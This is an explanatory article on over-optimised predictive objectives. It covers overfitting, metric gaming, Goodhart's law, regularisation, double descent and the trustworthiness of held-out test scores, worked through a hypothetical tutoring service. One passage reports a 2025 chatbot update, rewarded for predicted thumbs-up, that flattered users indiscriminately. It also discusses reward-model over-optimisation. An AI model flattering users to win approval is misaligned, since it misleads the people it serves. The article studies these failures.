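# Over-optimised predictive objectives: overfitting, metric gaming, and the roles of regularisation and task definition

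## What is a predictive objective, and how can it part from the aim?

A predictive objective is the measurable score that engineers try to improve when they train a model to predict something, such as the price of a house, the next word of a sentence, or the chance that a borrower will default. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the score on past cases looks good. The score is almost always a stand-in for what the model's users want, measured on a limited number of past cases. At first, improving the stand-in also improves the real thing, but past some point further gains in the score become useless or harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this the over-optimisation of a metric in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*.

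### From the aim to a model in use

Suppose an online tutoring service wants its pupils to learn algebra. This is its *aim*, the outcome that the people using the system want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The service has no record of learning, but it does record the rating of one to five stars that pupils can give each explanation. It therefore makes the star rating its *target variable*, the quantity that the model has to predict. A *label* is the recorded value of the target variable for one case. The service has 500 labels, each attached to a description of the pupil and the text of the explanation that the pupil read.

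Training also needs a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a single prediction was. A common choice is the squared error. If the model predicts 4.2 stars and the pupil gave 3, the loss is 1.2 squared, or 1.44. The training program averages the loss over the 500 cases and adjusts the parameters to lower that average. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) observe in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition, since training means reducing the loss.

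When a pupil gets stuck, a language model drafts several explanations. The trained model then predicts how this pupil would rate each one, and the pupil sees the draft with the highest predicted rating.

A *proxy* is any measurable score that someone optimises in place of the aim, and the service now depends on two. The predicted rating stands in for the stars a pupil would give, and the stars stand in for learning. Substitutions like the second are common. Thomas and Uminsky list clicks standing in for what readers like, pupils' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. Companies train chatbots using a similar pair of proxies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes training a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then using its predictions as the objective because careful human checking of every answer would cost too much.

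### Fitting, selecting and searching

Engineers use the word "optimising" for at least three activities in this story, and each has its own way of going wrong.

Fitting adjusts one predictor's parameters to reduce its loss on the 500 ratings. Some patterns in those ratings are accidental. For example, if the few pupils who read explanations with diagrams happened to be generous raters, a flexible model will predict higher ratings for explanations with diagrams. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes the general problem as two parameter settings that both perform well on the training data but differ on later cases. The training score gives no reason to prefer the setting that does better on those later cases.

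Selecting compares finished predictors. The service might train twenty models, score each on 100 ratings held out of training, and keep the winner. No parameters change during the comparison, but the winning score still tends to overstate how good the model is, because part of its lead may be luck on those 100 ratings. Public benchmarks encourage the same practice on a larger scale. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show that a model will perform well when the distribution changes.

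Searching means keeping the predictor fixed and varying its inputs, as the tutoring service does whenever it ranks drafts. Even if the predictor has no systematic error, the chosen draft will, on average, turn out worse than predicted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an unbiased estimate is no longer unbiased for an option picked because its estimate was highest. Suppose two drafts both deserve exactly 4 stars, and each prediction is independently half a star too high or too low with equal chance. The average prediction for either draft is 4, which is correct. But the higher of the two predictions is 4.5 three times out of four and 3.5 only when both errors are downward, so it averages 4.25. The service should therefore expect the draft it picks to deserve a quarter of a star less than predicted. With more drafts, this expected gap grows towards half a star.

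It helps to have a measure of how hard a search pushes. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares the distribution Q of what comes out of the search with the distribution P of what went in:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

The sum runs over all possible drafts x, and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. Suppose the service discards every draft in the lower half by predicted rating and shows the first one that remains. Each remaining draft is now twice as likely to appear as before, so the ratio Q/P is 2 for all of them and the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the filter kept only the top hundredth, the divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

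The simplest search is *best-of-n*, which draws n drafts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI gives its divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which for n = 4 is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. This formula is exact when no single draft has an appreciable probability. In general it is an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. For example, a language model that always produces the same draft has a divergence of zero for any n. Best-of-n applies only mild pressure because the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats would take an n of about 60,000. For more than that, engineers use reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's parameters until its drafts score well.

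### Three gaps between the score and the aim

To calculate how far the service's training score overstates what pupils get out of the system, we must express both in the same unit. We count a prediction of four stars or more as the verdict "good explanation", and define the score as the share of cases in which the verdict is right. On the training data, the verdict agrees with the pupil's stars in 450 of 500 cases, or 90%.

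Assume that, in use, the top-ranked draft always has a predicted rating of at least four stars. Every explanation pupils see is then predicted to be "good", so the score is just the share of shown explanations that actually earn four or five stars. To measure the aim, the service tests whether pupils shown these same explanations can solve a fresh problem of that kind a week later. This test is still only a measurement of learning, though a much closer one than stars. The following results are invented.

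| Quantity | Cases | Yardstick | Share right | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training score | the 500 past cases | stars | 90% | |
| Population score | all cases of the kind the 500 came from | stars | 81% | 9 points: sampling gap |
| Score in use | explanations that pupils now see | stars | 70% | 11 points: shift gap |
| Value for the aim | explanations that pupils now see | fresh problem solved | 52% | 18 points: target gap |

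In symbols, or nearly:

training score − value for the aim
= (training score − population score) + (population score − score in use) + (score in use − value for the aim)

The two middle quantities each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, and the 38 points between 90 and 52 split into gaps of 9, 11 and 18. This identity is just arithmetic, so it holds for any predictor, and any of the gaps can be negative. Small gaps do not make a model good, since a model that is right half the time on every line of the table has no gaps and is useless. The identity helps to locate where the points were lost, which matters because the remedies differ.

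The **sampling gap** is the difference between the 500 ratings and the whole population of pupils and explanations they came from. *Overfitting* is a gain on the training data that does not carry over to new cases of the same kind, so by definition it enlarges only this gap. The model that scores explanations with diagrams higher because of a few generous raters is overfitted. With 50,000 ratings instead of 500, this chance pattern would probably disappear.

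The **shift gap** arises because the cases in use are of a different kind. Human tutors wrote the explanations behind the 500 ratings, but a language model writes the new ones. Much of the statistical literature combines this gap with the previous one. *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the loss on the test population and the loss on a training sample that may come from another population. Separating the two gaps is useful for the tutoring service because more ratings of tutor-written explanations would not reduce the shift gap.

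The service causes some of the shift itself. Pupils see the drafts that the predictor ranked first, which are disproportionately ones it overrates, rather than typical drafts. So a harder search widens the shift gap even if nothing else changes. People can widen it too. If the service also buys explanations from freelance writers and pays them by predicted rating, the writers may notice that diagrams raise the prediction and start adding pointless ones. Predicted ratings then go up, but the stars stay the same. This is *metric gaming*, raising a score by means that do not serve what the score was meant to measure. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models this situation formally. The training data are clean, but the people whom the predictor will later score alter their inputs, at some cost to themselves, to get a better prediction.

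The **target gap** would remain if the model predicted every pupil's stars perfectly. An explanation that hands over the finished answer may please a tired pupil and teach nothing. Over-optimisation widens this gap when the search gets better at finding explanations that please, and gaming widens it when somebody sets out to please and not to teach. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback, uses this to separate over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on held-out data for the same task. An over-optimised one really does improve on the proxy, held-out data included, while the proxy moves away from what users need. (On the accounting here, over-optimisation can widen the shift gap as well, so Lambert's line is a little too clean.)

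Lambert gives an example similar to the tutoring service. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its chatbot model GPT-4o, trained partly with a reward for predicted thumbs-up from users. The updated model validated nearly anything, and it replied with admiration to a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in comparison tests had preferred it to the old version. Some expert testers had said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. The company withdrew the update three days after release.

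The gaps are not independent of each other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies reinforcement learning in which the best behaviour is the same under a true goal and a proxy goal in nearly all training cases, but differs in most later cases. The same can happen to the service. If stars and learning did not match in only 5 of every 100 past cases, the target gap on those cases could not have exceeded 5 points, whatever the model predicted. A gap of 18 points in use means that they do not match in at least 18 of every 100 explanations pupils now see, so stars have become a worse proxy for learning.

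That also shows that the split depends on where one measures the target gap. If the service had measured it on past cases, it would have attributed at most 5 points to the target gap and the rest to shift, with the same total of 38. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) splits its error this way. One term reflects whether a proxy outcome is reasonable in the absence of any shift, and further terms reflect what the shifts add. Both approaches are valid, but measuring the target gap in use has the advantage of measuring it on the pupils the service is teaching.

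### Goodhart's law

Writers on this subject often cite Goodhart's law, usually in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British monetary economist Charles Goodhart did not write that sentence, and his own version was narrower.

At the Bank of England in 1970, Goodhart helped to estimate how much money people hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years, the equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the new regime, under which banks competed for deposits by offering better interest, making the money total grow far faster than incomes would explain. Similar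 equations were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked in a footnote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". According to the encyclopedia entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

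The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made this point earlier, as Manheim (2020) acknowledges in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. In the text reprinted as Campbell (2011), he claims that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of his cases, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to test items. Campbell thought such tests were valuable under ordinary teaching but worthless as indicators once they became the goal of teaching.

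The popular version of Goodhart's law came two decades later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin, in 1996, and its spread to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about audit in British universities. This version applies to any measure and any target, whereas Goodhart's footnote concerned a relation between money and incomes that held until the authorities relied on it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, insists that the original covers only regularities that are real but depend on the institutions of their time, not spurious ones. An overfitted model has picked up a spurious regularity, and researchers still disagree over whether overfitting falls under the law at all.

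## Why does fitting the data too closely make predictions worse?

Overfitting begins with noise in the labels. Two pupils of equal ability may rate the same explanation three stars and five because one of them slept badly. Nothing in the tutoring service's records explains the difference. A flexible enough model can still reproduce both ratings by tying the two extra stars to some detail that differs between the cases, such as the hour of the day. The training error falls, but predictions for later pupils then vary with the hour for no reason.

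A rigid model cannot fit the data this closely. A straight line through 500 ratings will miss most of them, whereas a polynomial with 500 coefficients can pass through every one, provided no two cases share the same input. But the straight line will also miss any real pattern that curves, so a model that is too rigid can also predict poorly.

### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine that the service could collect 500 ratings many times over and train a fresh model each time. For any one new case, the predictions of these models would scatter around some average. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the predictions from that average. The *bias* is the distance between the average prediction and the true mean rating for such a case. The new rating also has noise of its own, which no model can predict. For squared error, the three add up:

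expected error on a new case = noise variance + bias² + variance

To see why, split the error into three parts: the new rating minus the true mean, the true mean minus the average prediction, and the average prediction minus this model's prediction. Squaring their sum also produces cross products, but these average to zero because the noise in a new rating is independent of the training sample and deviations from an average always average zero.

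Making a model more flexible usually lowers its bias and raises its variance. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) credits Geman and colleagues (1992) with the point that accepting more bias can lower variance. An example with four pupils shows how this trade can improve predictions.

### Ridge regression with four pupils

Suppose four pupils rate explanations out of 20. Two explanations have a diagram (x = +1) and two do not (x = −1), and y is the rating minus a known average. The true relationship is y = x + noise, so the expected rating is one point above the average with a diagram and one point below it without. The noise averages zero and has a variance of 4, so a typical rating is off by two points.

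Ordinary least squares estimates the slope as b = Σxy/Σx². The estimate is unbiased, and because Σx² = 4 here, its variance is 4/4 = 1. Its mean squared error is therefore 1, no better than always guessing a slope of zero.

*Ridge regression* adds a penalty on large slopes. It minimises Σ(y − bx)² + λb², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

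With λ = 4 the denominator doubles, so the penalty halves every estimate. This can reduce the error. Suppose the true value is 1 and the unpenalised estimate is either 0 or 2, with equal chance. It is always off by 1, so its mean squared error is 1. The halved estimate is either 0 or 1, so it is off by 1 half the time and exactly right otherwise, and its mean squared error is 0.5.

For a true slope β and noise variance σ², the squared bias is λ²β²/(Σx² + λ)² and the variance is σ²Σx²/(Σx² + λ)². The table gives both for the four pupils, with the resulting errors.

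| λ | Squared bias of b | Variance of b | Mean squared error of b | Expected error on the four training ratings | Expected error on new ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 3.08 | 4.68 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 4.13 | 4.63 |

As λ falls from 4 to 0, the model overfits more. The training error falls from 3.5 to 3, but the error on new ratings rises from 4.5 to 5, so the sampling gap doubles from 1 to 2. Even in the best row, the error on new ratings cannot be below 4, the variance of the noise.

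The derivative of squared bias plus variance with respect to λ has the same sign as λβ² − σ², so the error falls until λ = σ²/β² and rises afterwards. The best penalty is therefore the noise variance divided by the squared slope, here 4/1 = 4. This value doesn't depend on the number of pupils, although the same penalty shrinks the estimate less when there are more of them. With 400 pupils, Σx² would be 400 and λ = 4 would shrink the estimate by only 1%.

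The trouble is that nobody knows β in advance. If a diagram really added three points, λ = 4 would give a mean squared error of 2.5, against 1 with no penalty at all. A penalty is therefore a bet that slopes are small, and Bayesian statistics makes the bet explicit. Suppose that before seeing any ratings we believe the slope to be normally distributed around zero with variance τ². If the noise is normal too, the most probable slope given the data is the one that minimises

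Σ(y − bx)²/2σ² + b²/2τ²

Multiplying by 2σ² turns this into the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². If the noise variance is 4, choosing λ = 4 therefore means assuming that τ² = 1, and so that most slopes lie within about a point of zero.

### Other ways to hold a model back

Several other methods have a similar effect, and in the four-pupil example two of them have exactly the same effect. Training programs usually start with small weights and improve them in steps. Suppose the slope b starts at zero and each step adds one eighth of Σx(y − bx), the sum of each input times its current error. The first step takes b to Σxy/8, which is the ridge estimate with λ = 4. Further steps approach the unpenalised estimate. *Early stopping* ends training before b gets there, which limits how far the parameters move from their starting values. With many inputs, the match with ridge regression is only rough.

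*Added noise* limits how strongly a prediction reacts to small changes in the input. If the program repeatedly jitters every x at random with variance v, the expected training loss for the four pupils grows by 4vb². With v = 1, this is again the ridge penalty with λ = 4. *Dropout* adds noise inside a neural network by randomly switching off units during training.

*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of training cases whose labels should stay the same, such as photographs cropped slightly differently, so that the model can't rely on where an object sits in the frame. A ridge penalty penalises every large weight, whereas augmentation uses knowledge of the task to discourage reliance on specific features that people already know are irrelevant.

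Engineers still have to choose λ, the number of steps or the amount of noise. They can't rely on the training error, because in the table it is always lowest at λ = 0. *Cross-validation* divides the 500 ratings into, say, five groups, trains on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test. The engineers keep the setting with the lowest average error. This helps stop them from choosing a setting just because it fits the training data, but if they consult the cross-validation score often enough, they will start to overfit to that score too.

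### Networks that can fit anything

Statistical learning theory turned this reasoning into theorems about whole classes of models. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain its central result in terms of *capacity*, a measure of how flexibly a class of models can fit any labels. The theory guarantees that training error will be close to true error for every model in the class at once if and only if the capacity is finite and the sample is large enough. The smaller the capacity, the tighter the guarantee. Capacity differs from the number of parameters. For example, the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite capacity, because for any sample size there are points that these curves can separate in every possible way as α varies.

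On this view, a model should be simple or trade some fit for simplicity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether successful neural networks fit this description. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories such as cats and lorries, and replaced every label with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing. They had not changed the network or its training settings, so an inability to memorise could not explain why it predicted well when trained on the true labels.

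Zhang and colleagues then trained the same network on the true labels, with and without regularisers. Without augmentation or *weight decay* (the ridge penalty applied to a network's weights), it fitted the training set perfectly and classified 85.75% of new images correctly. With both, it classified 89.05% correctly. The regularisers made a larger difference on ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories. A larger network scored 59.8% there without any regularisers and 77.84% with augmentation, dropout and weight decay together. Augmentation alone raised the score to 72.95%, so most of the gain came from augmentation, which trains the network to ignore changes to an image that do not matter. They concluded that explicit regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions.

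When researchers randomised only part of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but the error on new images climbed steadily with the share of random labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that explanations based on the architecture alone are usually too weak. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no general guarantee could cover such networks. Suppose that even the best possible model would get 10% of noisy labels wrong. A model with zero training error would then have a gap of at least 10 points between its training error and its error on new data, however much data it was trained on.

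### A second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied what happens as models grow from small to very large. For each of 10,000 handwritten digits, they computed N random features, which are fixed wave-like functions of the digit's pixels. Training only had to find the N weights for combining these features. When many sets of weights fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

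As N grew, the error on new digits first fell and then rose, which is the standard textbook pattern. At N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit every training digit, its predictions were worthless. Beyond that point the error fell again and ended lower than that of the best small model. Belkin and colleagues called this pattern *double descent* and also found it in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks.

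The four-pupil formula, which gives the variance of the unpenalised slope as 4/Σx², explains the peak. If x hardly differed between pupils, so that Σx² was 0.04, the variance would be 100. A model with as many features as cases almost always contains some combination of features that varies this little, and an exact fit has to give that combination a very large weight. With many more features than cases, there are many exact fits, and the smallest-norm rule can pick one with small weights. In a demonstration with ten data points, the scaled norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

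A penalty also lowers the peak in test error. With Σx² = 0.04 and λ = 4, the mean squared error of the slope drops from 100 to just under 1. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that a well-tuned ridge penalty removes the peak in certain linear models, and found that it reduces the peak in neural networks. Without a penalty, more data can make predictions worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) keeps the number of parameters fixed and shows that test error rises as the sample grows towards the largest size the model can fit exactly.

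Noisy labels make the peak higher. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with image classifiers trained for up to 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. Their error can fall, rise and fall again during training, as well as when the model gets larger. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that early stopping makes the effect less pronounced.

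Double descent rarely appears outside such experiments, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025). Studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it, perhaps because developers routinely regularise. The curve also depends on measuring complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure. Belkin and colleagues themselves estimated that a network might need a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly. Many networks for ImageNet had fewer, so the old U-shaped curve was the better guide there. Double descent refutes the rule that a perfect fit means bad predictions, but it is a minor hazard in practice. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that test error can fall even while variance rises, if bias falls faster, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

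### How an exact fit can be harmless

The four pupils can also show how a model can reproduce every noisy label and still predict well. Suppose that, besides the slope b, the model has a separate number c for each pupil that affects only that pupil's prediction, which is now bx + 2c. With five adjustable numbers and four ratings, infinitely many settings fit exactly, so we choose the one with the smallest b² + Σc².

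An exact fit requires c = (y − bx)/2, so the quantity to minimise is b² + Σ(y − bx)²/4, which is a quarter of the ridge objective with λ = 4. The training error is zero because the private numbers fit the noise, leaving the slope to fit the pattern. A new pupil has no private number, so the model makes the same prediction as ridge regression, with an expected error of 4.5 compared with 5 for the ordinary line.

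This model overfits by the definition used here, because most of its gain on the training data does not carry over to new data. But the overfitting does no harm, so researchers call it *benign overfitting*. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because, in their view, "overfitting" already implies bad predictions.

Whether overfitting is harmless depends on the set-up. If the private numbers counted twenty times instead of twice, the equivalent λ would be 400, and the model would store the ratings while learning almost nothing about diagrams. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, where the predictions are roughly right but clearly worse, and catastrophic overfitting, where the model fits every training point and is wrong everywhere else, as at the peak of double descent.

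Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2020 when overfitting is benign in linear regression. As *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) summarises it, the spectrum of the input covariance needs heavy enough tails, meaning that the inputs must vary slightly in a great many directions besides the few that matter, so that the noise can be spread across them. But *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that if the true relation is not linear, the smallest-norm exact fit will generally not approach the best available predictor, even with unlimited data.

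In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this requires a new theory or is special to neural networks. He recommends a very flexible model with a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that rules none out. His main example is a polynomial with a penalty of γʲ times the squared coefficient of each term xʲ. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it multiplies x and 1,024 if it multiplies x¹⁰. A polynomial of order 150 with such a penalty fits simple data with a simple curve, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly, much like the networks of Zhang and colleagues. In a comparison on three kinds of data and a range of sample sizes, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both an unpenalised one and a polynomial of order 2. Wilson calls the bias-variance "trade-off" a misnomer because a model can have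 both low bias and low variance.

He backs the recipe with a theorem that is decades old. Before seeing the data, give every possible model a prior weight P, with the weights summing to at most 1. Then, for errors between 0 and 1 and n independent cases, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If the prior favours models that compress into short files, a model that takes k bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, δ = 0.05 and a training error of zero, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error of at most 26%, and one that compresses to 1,000 bits at most 8%. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, for which the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore separates highly compressible networks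 from those that memorise random labels, two cases that Zhang and colleagues had found hard to tell apart. For a real network with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6%. In a refinement called PAC-Bayes, the bound grows with the KL divergence between a distribution over models chosen before training and one chosen after it, so it is looser when the data have moved the distribution further.

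Larger networks often turn out to be more compressible after training, which would explain the second descent. Wilson suggests that good solutions take up a larger share of the parameter settings that fit the data as networks grow, but he regards the reason as an open question. He doubts that the training algorithm is the main reason for good predictions, since drawing settings at random until one fits can give comparable results. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) approaches the question from statistical physics and compares a network's ability to predict well to the rigidity of the wave function in a superconductor.

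Sterkenburg and colleagues think the appeal to simplicity is incomplete. The classical theorems connect good predictions to the capacity of a class of models. The new accounts rely instead on the simplicity of a single model, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. The length of a model's description depends on the language chosen for it. A bound like Wilson's is valid for any prior fixed in advance, but it is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under that prior, which is an assumption about the data. The norm is no more reliable as a measure of simplicity. Zhang and colleagues fitted a set of handwritten digits exactly, with a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved.

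The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wilson says that real-world data, like the networks, tend towards low complexity, and he does not claim that simple models predict well on all data. His theorem can certify a particular trained network, but it does not explain why photographs allow such a network to exist, which is what Sterkenburg and colleagues want explained. They cite evidence that the answer varies by field, including Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that the usual simplicity bias suits images but not data in tables.

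### Is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, treats overfitting as a strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure effectively enough makes the thing it stands for worse. He illustrates this by fitting the same ten points with three models built from random features. The model with 4 parameters misses the points but follows them smoothly. The model with 10 hits every point but swings wildly in between. The model with 10,000 also hits every point, but runs smoothly between them.

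This is a small example of double descent, and it counts against the strong version as a general law. The largest model optimises the training score as completely as the middle one, without comparable harm to its predictions. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this and lists greater capacity among the remedies for overfitting, though he thinks it would be a terrible way to fix institutions that pursue the wrong goals. He also notes that overfitting strictly means only that performance improves more on the proxy than on the goal, which can happen without performance on the goal getting worse.

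*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls overfitting a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. Lambert (see the previous section) distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting because an over-optimised model also scores well on held-out proxy data.

Much of this disagreement is about words. In the broad sense of "proxy" used so far, the error on 500 ratings is a proxy for the error on all ratings, and Gao and colleagues are right by definition. Lambert uses "proxy" to mean the reward model's score, on old and new cases alike, and in that sense a model can plainly over-optimise the proxy without overfitting. Gao and colleagues and Lambert could accept each other's facts. Steele's insistence that Goodhart's law concerns only real regularities is also a choice of definition. Predictions also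 stay the same whether one calls the decline of the true goal "strong", or an "extreme form" of the law, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does.

Ordinary noise can be enough for overfitting to make predictions worse, but it takes something more for selecting by a proxy to reduce the true value, rather than just improve it less than the proxy suggests. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, options with a higher proxy score always have a higher true value on average, though they are not as good as they look. When the noise varies as much as the true value, each extra point of proxy brings half a point of true value. Ridge regression applied the same halving to the four pupils, for the same reason. In that example, this mild kind of noise was enough to do harm, since removing the penalty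 raised the error on new ratings from 4.5 to 5. Fitting and selecting differ because a prediction has to be the right size, while choosing between options only requires putting them in the right order.

The dispute also affects which remedies would work. Lambert describes over-optimisation as a problem of measurement and not of generalisation, but he lists a reward model that overfits its training set among its sources. The experiments of Gao and colleagues suggest that this source is substantial. Training a reward model for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the final results, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons improved them considerably. Some over-optimisation therefore comes from a sampling gap in the reward model's training data, which more labels will shrink. However, a larger reward model replaced the human raters in those experiments, so there could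 be no target gap between what raters choose and what they want. More labels would not close that kind of gap.

Many standard examples of Goodhart's law also involve people who respond to the measure, like the freelance writers with their pointless diagrams. In overfitting, nobody responds this way, since the noise in 500 old ratings stays the same whatever the service does with its model.

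## How far can a held-out test score be trusted?

A *held-out test* is a set of labelled cases that engineers keep out of training and use to estimate performance on new cases. The estimate is unbiased for a single model that nobody has adjusted using the test. If the model's true accuracy is 80% and the test has 1,000 items, the score will usually be within two and a half points of 80%. When people use the scores to choose between models, as the tutoring service did, the chosen model's score tends to be higher than its true accuracy.

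### A thousand guessers

Suppose 1,000 classifiers answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and their scores vary around it with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best classifier scores about 55%, even though its expected score on new questions is still 50%.

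This kind of luck grows slowly. For k classifiers fixed before anyone sees the test, and n test items, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound:

probability that some score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With k and n both 1,000, all the scores are within 7.3 points of the truth with 95% probability. Because the error depends on k only through its logarithm, even a million guessers would raise the best score to only about 58%. More items help a good deal. On a test of 50,000 items, the best of 1,000 guessers would score about 50.7%.

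The tutoring service is worse off because it compares twenty models on only 100 held-out ratings. If every model were right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the highest score would be about 87%.

Picking the top scorer uses very little information from the test. Using all the scores can overfit the test far more. Suppose we take the same 1,000 guessers, discard those that scored 50% or less, and let the rest vote on every question. Each of the roughly 500 survivors is right on about 51.3% of these questions, but their majority vote is right on about 71%. On new questions, the vote is still right only half the time. Blum and Hardt call this a boosting attack. The error it produces grows with √(k/n), whereas the error from picking the best scorer grows with √((ln k)/n).

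A held-out score can mislead even when nobody is trying to game it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 input variables that were pure noise. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, which looks like a sensible check. The analyst then classified cases by a vote among the 500 kept variables with the strongest correlations in the training data. This vote scored over 63% on the held-out data, but its true accuracy was 50%. Cross-validation would not have helped, since the same data would still have been used both to pick the variables and to judge the result. This problem arises from *adaptive reuse*, in which what the analyst tries next depends on what the test has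 already revealed.

### Rationing the answers

One way to limit the damage from revealing held-out scores is to reveal less about them. Dwork and colleagues put a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a statistic such as a model's accuracy, the program computes it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the results differ by less than a threshold, which has a little random noise added, the program returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted much. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

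The noise makes the procedure *differentially private*, meaning that changing any one held-out case would hardly alter the probabilities of the answers. The analyst therefore cannot learn about individual cases or fit models to them. The analyst can then ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few concern overfitted models.

In the noise experiment, Thresholdout with a threshold of four points prevented the false score of 63%. When 20 of the 10,000 variables carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. But these settings were much looser than the proof requires. To guarantee answers to 1,000 questions within five points, at 95% confidence and with a budget of one, the theorem requires about seven million held-out cases. The experiment used 10,000 cases, so the guarantee did not apply, but its success is evidence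 that the method works in that setting.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a remedy for public contests, where participants submit answers and a leaderboard shows their scores. It posts a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one point, the posted score can improve at most 100 times, however many entries the participant submits. The boosting attack gains little against the Ladder because, in a random sequence of 1,000 scores, a new best appears only about seven times. The attacker can therefore identify about seven useful voters instead of 500.

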